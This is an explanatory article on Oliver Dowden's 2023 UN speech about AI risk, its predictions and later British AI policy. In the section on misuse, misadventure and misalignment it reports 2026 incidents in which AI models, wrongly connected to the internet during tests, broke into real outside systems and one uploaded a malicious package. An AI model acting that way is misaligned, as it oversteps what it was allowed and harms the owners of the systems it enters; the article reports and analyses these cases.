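# Oliver Dowden's speech on artificial intelligence to the UN General Assembly, September 2023

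## Why did Britain use its UN address to talk about AI?

On Friday 22 September 2023 Oliver Dowden, then Britain's Deputy Prime Minister, addressed the United Nations General Assembly in New York and spent most of the speech on artificial intelligence (AI). He told the other governments that regulation was falling behind the technology, that the most serious risks included losing control of the machines, and that Britain would hold an AI Safety Summit in November to start dealing with these risks. The summit, an intergovernmental meeting at Bletchley Park, was forty days away.

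Dowden (2023), in *Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden’s speech to the UN General Assembly*, began with the earthquake in Morocco and the flood in Libya. He gave a line each to climate change, migration and the Sustainable Development Goals (the UN's 2030 targets on poverty, health and other issues), and more time to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. "These are the issues of the moment," he said. "But I want to focus on another challenge." From that second sentence on, he spoke about AI, which took up about 1,720 of the roughly 2,010 words (86%) in the text on GOV.UK, the British government's website.

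### The general debate and Dowden's office

Dowden spoke in the general debate, the yearly session in which each UN member state addresses the General Assembly. Countries speak in turn, with a right of reply for those who want it, and no vote follows. According to UNRIC's *Key facts to know about UN General Assembly* (2026), a guide from the UN's information centre for Western Europe, governments use their turn to raise a topic that matters to them. The UN also proposes a theme, which the United Nations' *General Assembly* page for 2023 gives as "Rebuilding trust and reigniting global solidarity", with faster progress on the Sustainable Development Goals as the purpose. Speakers are only loosely bound by the theme, and Dowden gave the goals a single line.

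The guideline for each speech is 15 minutes. Dowden's lasted 19 minutes and 19 seconds, according to the United Nations' *United Kingdom* (2023) video entry. That was close to the previous year's average of around 19 minutes, reported in West Hawaii Today's *Everything you need to know about this year’s meeting of leaders* (2023). Brazil speaks first by tradition and the United States second as host. UNRIC explains that the order after that depends on a formula that includes the speaker's rank, geographical balance and the date of the request. Rank probably helps to explain why Britain spoke on the evening of the fourth day.

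Dowden had been deputy prime minister for five months when he gave the speech. The government appointed him on 21 April 2023, hours after Dominic Raab resigned over a report into claims of bullying (Deccan Herald, 2023). Britain has no equivalent of the American vice president. The title of deputy prime minister carries no automatic powers, and its holder has about as much influence as the prime minister allows. The Institute for Government's *The deputy prime minister and first secretary of state* lists Dowden among the ministers said to have acted as a "fixer", someone who chases progress and brokers deals between departments on the prime minister's behalf.

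Dowden was also Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, which meant he ran the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government. The UK government's *Deputy Prime Minister* page lists national security, cyber security and economic security among the role's duties, but not technology policy. That belonged to Michelle Donelan, the science and technology secretary, who had opened the formal preparations for the summit earlier that month. Dowden therefore spoke as the prime minister's trusted deputy with a security brief, and he told the Assembly, "I do not stand here claiming to be an expert on AI".

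### Why Rishi Sunak stayed at home

Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, missed his first chance to address the General Assembly and sent Dowden, his deputy, instead. The last prime minister to miss the gathering was David Cameron in 2013, who also sent his deputy, Nick Clegg. According to the Independent's *Sunak defends decision to snub United Nations summit in New York*, Sunak cited "pressures on my diary" when he spoke to reporters on the way to the G20 summit in India. He pointed to the leaders he was meeting there and would soon meet at a European summit, and called his absence "the right choice to make".

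Officials confirmed on 25 August that Sunak would not go, and more than 100 leaders of British charities wrote to him that day to object, according to the aid network Bond's *Over 100 NGOs call for Rishi Sunak to attend the SDG Summit* (2023). They complained that he would miss that week's summit on the Sustainable Development Goals, held at the halfway point to 2030, even though Britain had helped to write the goals in 2015. They added that he had already missed a summit on development finance in Paris in June. Stephanie Draper, Bond's chief executive, said that rebuilding Britain's reputation with poorer countries "requires being present as a starting point". David Lammy, foreign affairs spokesman for the opposition Labour Party, called the absence a low point of an "isolationist foreign policy".

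A second possible explanation involves climate. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, held a Climate Ambition Summit that same week and let only leaders with concrete plans for cutting emissions speak. The UN's list of 41 speakers, published on 19 September, did not include Britain, Ahmed (2023) reported for the news agency AFP. A source told the news site Climate Home, in a story that appears as Changemakr's *‘First movers’ only*, that the British and American governments had urged Guterres to let them speak but had failed to meet his criteria.

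The dates don't quite support the idea that Sunak stayed away to avoid the embarrassment of having no slot at the climate summit. Officials had confirmed his absence more than three weeks before the list of speakers came out, so only an earlier private warning could have influenced him. Joe Biden had no slot either, and he still came to New York to address the Assembly.

Sunak's absence was also not exceptional that year. Murphy pointed out in *Ukraine, AI and sustainable development to top UK agenda at UN gathering* that Emmanuel Macron, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin were not expected either. Of the five permanent members of the Security Council, only the United States sent its leader. A busy diary may well be most of the reason Sunak stayed away, but it still means that he ranked the UN below other meetings, as his critics said.

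### How AI became a British cause

By September the government had been working on AI for months, which helps explain the choice of subject. In May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, three leading AI companies, in Downing Street. At the end of that month the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement, signed by hundreds of researchers and executives, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

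On 7 June, the week after the experts' warning, Sunak announced before a meeting with Biden in Washington that Britain would host the first major global summit on AI safety. The UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* referred to the warning. It also promoted Britain heavily, stating that the country ranked third in AI behind the United States and China, that the industry employed 50,000 people there, and that leaving the European Union allowed it to act "more quickly and agilely". When reporters in Washington asked why the United States should listen to a "mid-sized nation" on the subject, Sunak replied, according to Verdict, that the country "happens to be a global leader".

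Five days later he opened London Tech Week, an industry conference. In *PM London Tech Week speech*, Sunak (2023) said he wanted Britain to be "not just the intellectual home but the geographical home" of global AI safety regulation. He compared the planned summit to COP, the yearly UN climate conference, and announced that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain early or priority access to their models for safety research. Most of the speech was a pitch to investors. Economic growth was one of his five priorities as prime minister, and he treated leadership on safety as part of making Britain the best country in the world for technology companies. The government had both motives from the start, and Dowden linked them again in New York, where he called making a success of AI and making it safe "two sides of the same coin".

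Britain brought the campaign to the UN in July, when it held the rotating presidency of the Security Council and could put subjects of its choice on the agenda. James Cleverly, the Foreign Secretary, chaired the Council's first formal meeting on AI on 18 July. The UK government's *Foreign Secretary to call for international cooperation to manage the global implications* lists the three speakers he invited as Guterres, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Zeng Yi, a Chinese professor of AI. Massoud (2023), in *UK's Cleverly says nations must work together on AI governance*, wrote that London was seeking "a global leadership role" on guardrails for AI. *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a briefing published the day before the meeting by Security Council Report, an independent group that follows the Council, placed the meeting within a "broader campaign by the UK". The group also expected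 members to disagree about whether the Security Council was the right place to discuss AI.

Cleverly and Dowden spoke in the same city nine weeks apart, but their emphasis differed considerably. Cleverly's speech, *United Nations Security Council session on Artificial Intelligence*, covered disinformation, weapons of mass destruction and decisions on the battlefield, and offered four principles: AI should be open, responsible, secure and resilient. Both men promoted the summit, but only Dowden mentioned extinction or machines escaping human control. He quoted the extinction statement in full and named "the danger of losing control of the machines themselves" among the most serious risks the summit would examine.

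By then the government was settling what the summit would cover. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's introduction for participants and the public, came out on 25 September, three days after Dowden spoke. It identified two kinds of risk for the meeting: misuse, such as help with biological or cyber attacks, and loss of control over advanced systems. Dowden had named all of these in New York, so his listeners already knew the outline of the agenda.

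The general debate let Britain put its case to all 193 UN member states, most of which would not be at the Bletchley summit. The organisers had limited the summit to around 100 participants, including companies and academics.

### What "frontier AI" meant

Dowden used the phrase "frontier AI" throughout without defining it. In the September introduction, the UK government defined it as "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that can do many kinds of work and match or exceed the best models then in existence. In a discussion paper for the summit, the government gave as examples the language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard, the leading chatbots of 2023.

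An older definition of frontier AI was in circulation when Dowden spoke. *Frontier AI Regulation*, published in July by researchers from OpenAI, DeepMind, Microsoft and elsewhere, defined it as "highly capable foundation models" that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose "severe risks to public safety", in wording quoted by the law firm Bristows. (A foundation model is one that developers train on very broad data and can adapt to many uses.) The government dropped the reference to danger and kept only capability, which is more practical because officials can compare a new model with existing ones before anybody knows what harm it might do. The drawback is that a model that counted as frontier AI in 2023 stops counting as better ones arrive.

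### Dowden's week

Five days before the speech, the government presented the trip as being mainly about the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. *UK to announce action to help achieve the UN’s Sustainable Development Goals* said Dowden would tell the General Assembly that the world must recommit to the goals. Further down, it added that on Friday he would call for cooperation on AI, so that all countries benefited and nobody misused it. Charities had asked for the prime minister to attend and for a renewed commitment to the goals. Dowden, his deputy, went instead and gave a speech mainly about AI, with only a dozen or so words on the goals.

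On Wednesday 20 September, before his speech on AI, Dowden addressed a Security Council session on Ukraine attended by the country's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy. In *Deputy Prime Minister's speech at the United Nations Security Council*, Dowden (2023) condemned the invasion as an attack on the UN Charter and promised another £3 million for a scheme to send Ukrainian grain to poor countries. The speech mentioned AI once, alongside poverty and climate change, in a list of problems that countries have to confront together.

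Much of the rest of Dowden's visit was also about AI. He went to a technology summit in Washington and hosted a meeting on AI for digital ministers, and the UK government had also planned talks for him with technology companies. Cleverly, who had arrived earlier, was scheduled to co-convene an event on the Monday with Antony Blinken, the US Secretary of State, on how AI could speed up progress towards the development goals. That event was probably the closest Britain came that week to linking its own priority, AI, with the UN's focus on development.

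### Three texts of one speech

The speech exists in three written versions. Britain filed a twelve-page script with the United Nations, set in short lines with the pauses marked. The government published another version on GOV.UK on 23 September. The UN's verbatim record of the meeting, document A/78/PV.11, is the official account of what delegates heard.

Most of the differences are trivial. Governments must act "at great speed" in the script and "at speed" in the record. Sunak has put AI safety at the forefront of "our ambitions" in the script and "his ambitions" on GOV.UK, and the second wording ties the policy slightly more closely to him. Where the script and GOV.UK differ, the record usually matches GOV.UK, so whoever prepared the website's text was probably working from the speech as Dowden gave it.

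That person also made mistakes, one of which garbles an important sentence about why governments have to check AI models themselves and cannot leave it to the companies. On GOV.UK, Dowden argues that only nation states can provide "the most significant national security concern reassurance that has been allayed". The script filed with the United Nations has "reassurance that the most significant national security concerns have been allayed", and the record is intelligible too. GOV.UK also has a stray full stop in the middle of a long sentence about the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous unsolved questions in mathematics. It cuts off the sentence's ending, the prediction that frontier AI would answer at least some of the great open questions of science "in our lifetimes".

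## What did the speech say AI would do, and has it proved right?

The most testable prediction in the speech is in the sentence that GOV.UK cut in half. In the United Nations script, Dowden argued that if you believe humans will one day decode the smallest particles and the farthest reaches of the universe, solve the Millennium Prize Problems and fully understand viruses, "then you will surely agree" that frontier AI will deliver at least some of those answers sooner, because it adds to "the sum total of our intelligence".

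Dowden's argument is weaker than his "surely" suggests, because it assumes that AI adds the right kind of intelligence. A person can be confident that a problem has a solution and still doubt that a language model will help anyone find it. But his prediction was modest: with AI, we would find some answers sooner than we otherwise would, within the lifetimes of the people listening. One of his examples also had a clear endpoint.

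### The mathematics came early

The Clay Mathematics Institute picked seven unsolved problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each. When Dowden spoke, mathematicians had settled only one, the Poincaré conjecture. Grigori Perelman posted the proof online in 2002 and 2003 and later turned down the money, according to *7道百萬數學題 AI宣稱攻下2道半* (陳, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the seven problems. Between September and November 2026, AI systems and the people working with them settled two and a half of the remaining six.

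The Navier–Stokes problem was solved first. It asks whether the equations for fluid flow allow a smooth flow in three dimensions to break down, with some quantity growing without limit in a finite time. On 8 September OpenAI announced that they do. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), the company had set 10,000 autonomous AI agents on the problem, and a computer had checked the result in Lean, a programming language for writing machine-verifiable proofs. The question had been open for roughly 90 years, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), and the agents needed 88 hours. Dowden's line that "in AI time, years are days even hours" sounded exaggerated in 2023, but it fits this result.

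Critics complained that OpenAI's proof relies on an external force designed to make the fluid blow up, which they considered a loophole in the wording of the problem. OpenAI has said it won't claim the prize. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a proof for the harder case with no force, but by the end of the month they had not released the proof's central computer calculation.

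The half refers to Yang–Mills theory, which describes the strong force that binds quarks inside protons. The prize problem asks for a proof that the theory exists as consistent mathematics and that it has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. OpenAI proved existence in October, but the mass gap is still open. A committee of five experts then examined the work, and its report shows what is left for people to do after a machine check. A computer can determine whether a proof is valid, but people must still decide whether it proves the intended theorem. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that OpenAI's formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to show that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills. They wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. They also found that OpenAI had not properly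 credited the earlier work on which the construction rests.

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and is the most famous of the seven, came next. It concerns where a certain function equals zero, which bears on how the prime numbers are spread out. On the same day as the second Navier–Stokes announcement, Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, two separate tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independently written checkers had accepted every step.

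So AI did "unlock at least some of those answers", a little over three years after Dowden said it would, and it almost certainly "expedited" the timetable as well. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. A panel of skilled forecasters had put the chance of another Millennium problem being solved by the end of 2026 at 10%. However, months before Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Maria Masullo had shown other mathematicians a draft proof of about 900 pages, written without AI. They were still working through it in late November. If it holds up, AI brought the answer to that question forward by months rather than decades.

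Dowden said frontier AI could "reimagine our understanding of science", but nobody has yet explained the ideas in the Riemann proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) called the announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" and expected that reaching "rigorous human understanding" would be arduous. Under the institute's rules, a solution must be published and then withstand at least two years of scrutiny before the institute pays anyone, so no prize money is due before the end of 2028.

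Mathematics is also the field where his prediction is easiest to fulfil. A machine can check a proof in a day, but checking a theory of how a virus behaves requires people to do experiments. The Yang–Mills result shows that a theory physicists already use is sound, which falls well short of decoding the mysteries of the smallest particles. As Williams points out, the ability that settled the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding.

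### Promises that can't fail

Dowden then said that the models under development in September 2023 "could" deliver the energy efficiency needed to beat climate change, raise crop yields, detect chronic diseases and pandemics, improve supply chains, and make businesses and governments more productive. Those models have since been replaced, and climate change and hunger remain. That doesn't refute him, because he claimed only that the models could do these things.

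Some of the developments on Dowden's list were already under way. Months earlier, Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey had said that AI was speeding up drug discovery and improving the diagnosis of disease. Sceptics also accepted part of the list. In *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, O'Shaughnessy (2023) expected AI to raise productivity by helping people draft text and analyse data, as word processors and search engines had done. People disagreed about how large the gains would be, and Dowden gave no figure.

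Dowden's boldest promise was that "every single challenge" discussed at that year's General Assembly "could be improved or even solved by AI". It was also his vaguest, because he gave no date, no measure and no minimum size for an improvement. The challenges included Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which would count as improved if an AI translation program had saved the diplomats an hour. A few minutes earlier, Dowden had himself explained what would solve it: "Putin could end this war tomorrow." Ending the war that way depends on Putin's decision, and it isn't obvious that more intelligence in the world would change it.

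Dowden was most excited by the idea that AI would be "a democratising tool, open to everyone". Plenty of people can use AI, but they can't necessarily use the models behind the scientific advances he also hoped for. The Navier–Stokes proof is one of the best pieces of evidence for his prediction about science, but OpenAI had not released the internal model behind it to the public.

### Misuse, misadventure and misalignment

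Dowden first listed four dangers that he said the world had "already seen": teenagers hacking bank details, terrorists targeting government systems, criminals fooling voters with deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) and bots, and states suppressing their own people. He cited no specific cases, so his audience had to take on trust how much AI had contributed.

He then turned to frontier AI and said its main risks would come from "misuse, misadventure, or misalignment with human objectives". He didn't define the terms, but they have fairly settled meanings. Misuse means that a person deliberately uses a working system to do harm. Misadventure is accidental harm caused by someone's mistake; British coroners use the word for a death that results when a deliberate act unexpectedly goes wrong. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims that differ from those its makers or users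 intend, which can happen even when the user is honest and careful.

Dowden said that AI's makers can't predict what their systems will do, and that the risks "therefore" come from the sources he listed. That reasoning holds for accidents and misalignment but not for misuse, because a criminal is best served by a tool that does exactly what it is told.

The three words describe types of cause, and a single event can have several, as a series of incidents in the summer of 2026 showed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Meta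 and Google confirmed similar break-ins by their own models, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September.

The configuration mistake was misadventure, but Anthropic also judged the models' behaviour misaligned, because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued the task recklessly. It found no attempt to hide anything. Misuse is the one category that doesn't apply, and only because the people giving the orders meant no harm. A criminal would have asked for much the same actions. Misadventure and misalignment need different remedies. Properly isolating the test machines would have prevented all four break-ins, but the models would have been just as willing to ignore the signs the next time somebody made a mistake.

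Deliberate misuse has grown as well. Dowden warned that AI could "increase the ability of people to carry out cyber attacks", and on 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026) says the attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones. The agency had seen no new kinds of attack, but the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent. Ordinary good security would have stopped nearly all of them. So Dowden was right that AI would help attackers, though the damage so far falls well short of the extreme risks he had in mind.

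### Do the makers know how it works?

Dowden said that "many argue" the creators of this technology "don't even know how it works", can't explain why it does what it does and can't predict what it will do. This was a fair report of what many people argued, but as a claim about the systems it was too strong in one respect. Developers know exactly how they build and train a model, though they can't explain how the billions of numbers that training produces lead to a particular answer.

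Interpretability researchers try to explain what a model does by studying what goes on inside it, and three years of work have brought real but partial progress. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and that the team was moving away from that goal towards safety work likely to produce benefits within 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into readable text was going better, and Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools, though the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence. Dowden's description has held up rather well, since one of the best-placed groups in the world has stopped aiming for a full explanation.

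The opposite view now looks wrong. In May 2023 Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science and AI, described AI systems as "computer programmes that do what they are programmed to do". Claude has since broken into strangers' computers, which nobody programmed it to do.

### Superintelligence "a few years away"

Dowden said that the leading companies' "stated aim" was to build superintelligence, AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way, and that some of the people working on it "think it is just a few years away". He was again accurately reporting an opinion. Eight days earlier O'Shaughnessy, then a visiting fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, had written that the belief had long existed "in corners of Silicon Valley", though he didn't think much of it himself.

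He argued that developers were extrapolating from a recent trend in which more data and computing power produced better models, and that nothing guaranteed the trend would last. They might run out of good text, and the costs would be hard to sustain. He said the models still made up basic facts and coped poorly with anything unfamiliar. In his view, the credit for discoveries attributed to AI belonged to the scientists who had recast old problems into a form that a machine could handle.

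That last point is much harder to defend after 2026. OpenAI's mathematicians directed the Navier–Stokes effort, but 10,000 agents working on their own for 88 hours are more than a clever scientist's tool. The trend has also continued, and forecasters have brought their dates forward in response. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, gave a 35–65% chance in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Another forecasting group, Sentinel, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW's *'I was seriously wrong'* (November 2026).

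A date of 2028 would be five years after the speech, which is a fair reading of "a few years". But superintelligence has not arrived, and forecasters who have just revised their dates sharply may have to revise them again. The Riemann proof doesn't settle whether superintelligence is near. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of AI safety, regards it as the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Williams takes that possibility seriously but also allows that AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

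### Was there an expert consensus?

Dowden expected some listeners to find the warnings sensationalist or "in the realm of science-fiction". He responded by quoting the extinction statement, then said that governments would "ignore this expert consensus at the peril of all of our citizens".

The 22-word statement says that reducing the risk of extinction "should be a global priority", but it gives no probability, date, policy or description of how extinction would happen. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did much of the early work behind today's AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Later in the speech, Dowden named Bengio as one of the experts the British government had recruited to its Frontier AI Taskforce.

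Other experts objected as soon as the statement came out. Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI* collects comments from ten British academics. Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of AI and robotics at Sheffield, was the bluntest, saying "there is no existential threat or any evidence for one". He pointed to systems already in use in policing, job interviews and airport surveillance that were inaccurate and biased against women, disabled people and people of colour. He said that looking for risks that might never exist distracted from these problems. Aitken suspected that technology companies talked about dangerous AI to create this distraction and avoid being held to account.

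Nello Cristianini of Bath made the narrower complaint that the signatories should describe a path from AI to the deaths of eight billion people, if they knew of one. This seems the fairest of the objections, because the statement's vagueness allowed so many people to sign. Someone who puts the risk at 1% can endorse the statement as easily as someone who puts it at 50%. Readers also disagreed about what it meant. Oscar Mendez Maldonado of Surrey took it mainly as a warning about people using AI maliciously or carelessly, while Aitken thought it was about machines outgrowing us.

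Several of the ten were closer to Dowden. Maria Liakata of Queen Mary University of London wanted governments to discuss and mitigate the risk of extinction, though she ranked fake content, job losses and the concentration of power above it. Tony Cohn of Leeds thought human-level AI was not imminent, but that the time to start planning for much more powerful systems was "certainly now". Martyn Thomas of Gresham College thought it prudent to treat AI as a threat to human existence unless somebody could prove it wasn't.

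Much of the disagreement is about whether worrying about extinction takes attention away from present harms. O'Shaughnessy thought that in practice it does. His example was the voluntary commitments that the White House had negotiated with AI companies that summer, which covered only models more powerful than any then in existence and so largely left out products already on sale. Schneier and Sanders (2023), in *AI Risks*, sympathised with those who put present harms first, but thought a civilisation should be able to deal with more than one problem at a time. Both views can be right, because governments could address both problems even though the one in O'Shaughnessy's example had not.

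None of these critics was responding to Dowden's speech. Sharkey and the other academics were commenting on the statement in the spring. O'Shaughnessy wrote with the British summit in mind, but published before the speech. Schneier and Sanders, writing about the AI debate in general, described "deeply divided factions": people who fear catastrophe, people who want to fix today's injustices, and people who think mainly about national security and business.

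A list of signatures can't show a consensus, because it includes only the people who agree and leaves out those who refused or were never asked. Ten academics chosen by a press office aren't a representative sample either. Hundreds of signatures do show that many serious people, including some who were building the systems, thought the danger deserved the attention of governments. That was enough to answer the charge that the danger was science fiction, and Dowden should have claimed no more than that. The break-ins of 2026 raise problems for Sharkey's position too. They were very far from causing extinction, but they are some evidence that capable systems can act against their makers' intentions in the real world.

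### What Dowden left out

Dowden promised that AI would raise productivity in business and government but didn't mention jobs, although Rogoyski had warned that AI could displace them too quickly for society to adapt, with a shock on the scale of Covid. Dowden also didn't mention discrimination, the harm that Sharkey put first. O'Shaughnessy had noticed the same gap in the plans for the summit, which centred on "safety" and not on privacy, labour or human rights. He thought that treating AI as a security matter pushed decisions into forums where poorer countries and civil society had little say. Dowden presented the security agenda at the General Assembly, where they have more say.

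Dowden was right to be selective in a short speech, but he covered AI's benefits more broadly than its dangers. He discussed benefits for every problem on the UN's agenda, while the dangers he described were mostly crime, repression and catastrophe.

The strangest omission is autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Dowden was addressing the United Nations, had just condemned a war, and said that AI would change defence. Cleverly's speech in July had at least mentioned battlefield decisions.

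## What did the speech ask governments to do, and what have they done?

Dowden began his case for government action by conceding, "I do not believe we can hold back the tide." He saw "no future" in which AI failed to develop at an extraordinary pace. Companies and countries had entered a "globally competitive race" and would push as far and as fast as they could. He applauded the leading companies for their voluntary safety commitments, but clearly thought promises would not be enough under that pressure. He argued that governments therefore had to develop rules in parallel with the technology, and to do so together, because some technology companies have "country-sized influence" and no state can make AI safe alone.

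Dowden asked governments for five things: regulation developed alongside the technology, testing by people outside the AI companies, a permanent body to do the testing, international meetings more often than once a year, and "a new form of multilateralism". He proposed no treaty, law or regulator, and he admitted that governments might not know "even the fora in which we must determine" the risks. As a result, other countries could easily agree with him without making commitments that anyone could readily hold them to.

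If competition is too strong for anybody to pause AI development, it may also be too strong for governments to bind their own companies. Dowden didn't address this problem in his argument, and three years later a British minister cited the same competition as a reason not to legislate.

### The pause that Dowden rejected

Dowden said he was rejecting "entreaties" from "some experts earlier in the year". He almost certainly meant *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published on 22 March 2023. The signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted labs and independent experts to use the time to write shared safety protocols, and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs wouldn't agree quickly.

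No leading lab paused. Elon Musk, who had signed the open letter calling for a pause, launched a rival AI company in July 2023. Yoshua Bengio, who had also signed, was advising the British government by September.

The tide was not quite a fair image for what the signatories wanted. They said explicitly that they wanted to pause only the training of the largest models for six months, not AI development in general. Someone could believe that AI is unstoppable and still support such a pause.

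Dowden didn't name the voluntary commitments he praised, but he probably meant those the White House had negotiated that summer. Seven companies signed in July and eight more on 12 September, ten days before the speech. They promised to have people inside and outside the company test models before release, to share information about risks, to guard the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and to develop ways of marking AI-generated content. The White House set no penalty for companies that broke these promises.

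In autumn 2026 two of the leading companies held back new models. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He said no incident had prompted the delay.

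So a company in the race can choose to slow down, contrary to the strongest reading of Dowden's argument. But the effect on the race looks tiny. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Dowden was right about what one company can achieve alone. But the signatories of 2023 wanted all the labs to stop together, and nobody has tried that. On 6 December 2026, Jaan Tallinn, an Anthropic investor who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, was still calling for a pause in training, according to *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026).

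### Parallel regulation

Dowden told the Assembly that leaders had always responded to new technology with "retrospective regulation" and couldn't do so with AI. In an interview with the Financial Times in New York, he said governments had been too slow with social media and "cannot do it after the event with AI."

His own government's policy was more relaxed. It set out five principles, including safety, fairness and transparency, in the white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, published a week after the pause letter, and asked existing regulators to apply them in their own fields. It planned no new regulator and, at first, no new AI law. This works tolerably for an AI tool that reads X-rays, because a medical regulator already exists. But a general-purpose model falls in no regulator's field, so nobody was responsible for the frontier AI that worried Dowden.

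Five weeks after Dowden's speech, Sunak (2023) said in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", and asked how anyone could "write laws that make sense for something we don't yet fully understand". The two positions can just about be reconciled, since Dowden had also wanted lawmakers to understand the risks in advance, and he spoke of "guardrails" and "governance" as well as regulation. Still, Sunak wanted understanding first and law afterwards, whereas Dowden had asked for a parallel process. At the Bletchley summit a week later, Sunak conceded that "binding requirements" would probably be necessary, but thought that for now it was better to move quickly without laws, according to Newswav's *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models* (2023).

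Labour won the July 2024 election and promised to go further. Deniston, Edwards and Bond quote the new government's intention to "establish the appropriate legislation" for AI in *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*. (In the King's Speech, the monarch reads out the government's plans for the parliamentary session.) According to Tech Monitor, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said a bill would turn the companies' voluntary testing agreements into legal obligations.

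The government has not introduced the bill. In the King's Speech of 13 May 2026 it announced 37 bills but again no AI bill, an absence that IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* (2026) calls conspicuous. The closest measure was a planned law on "sandboxes", schemes that temporarily relax regulation so that businesses can test new products, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* (2026).

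The break-ins and other incidents of summer 2026 put the question back on the agenda. Andy Burnham was prime minister by then, and in September his government declined to support a bill by the MP Alex Sobel to ban the development of superintelligence, though it was exploring narrower measures (Figueiredo 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, then argued that Britain had in effect banned it already, because the country lacks the energy and data centres and copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier language model there (Breese 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, told the news site Tech Policy Press that Narayan was overstating the law. A developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the copyright owners, but probably commits no crime. A ban in Britain would also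 do little to protect people there from a superintelligence built in California.

Within weeks Narayan (2026) sounded different, saying in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* on 12 October, "We will legislate wherever necessary." A week later the government tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Smith (2026) in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, if an energy company or a data centre relied on an AI model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier, wherever in the world it was based. The government could then inspect the developer, test its systems and apply sanctions if it refused to cooperate. The details would still have to wait for secondary legislation and a consultation with industry, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

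The amendment is the closest Britain has come to what Dowden asked for, but it is a cyber security measure with AI added late. On 18 November a committee of MPs reported that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps, including no legal right of access to models, no duty to report incidents and no power to stop a release.

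Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a frontier AI law on 6 December. Corbett (2026) quotes him in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* as saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks go away. Constantin reports that Reynolds told the BBC that no single country could pass such a law, that much of the AI race was between the United States and China, and that Britain might lose access to the best models if it tried. Reynolds thought the race made regulation by Britain alone dangerous, whereas Dowden had thought it made regulation urgent.

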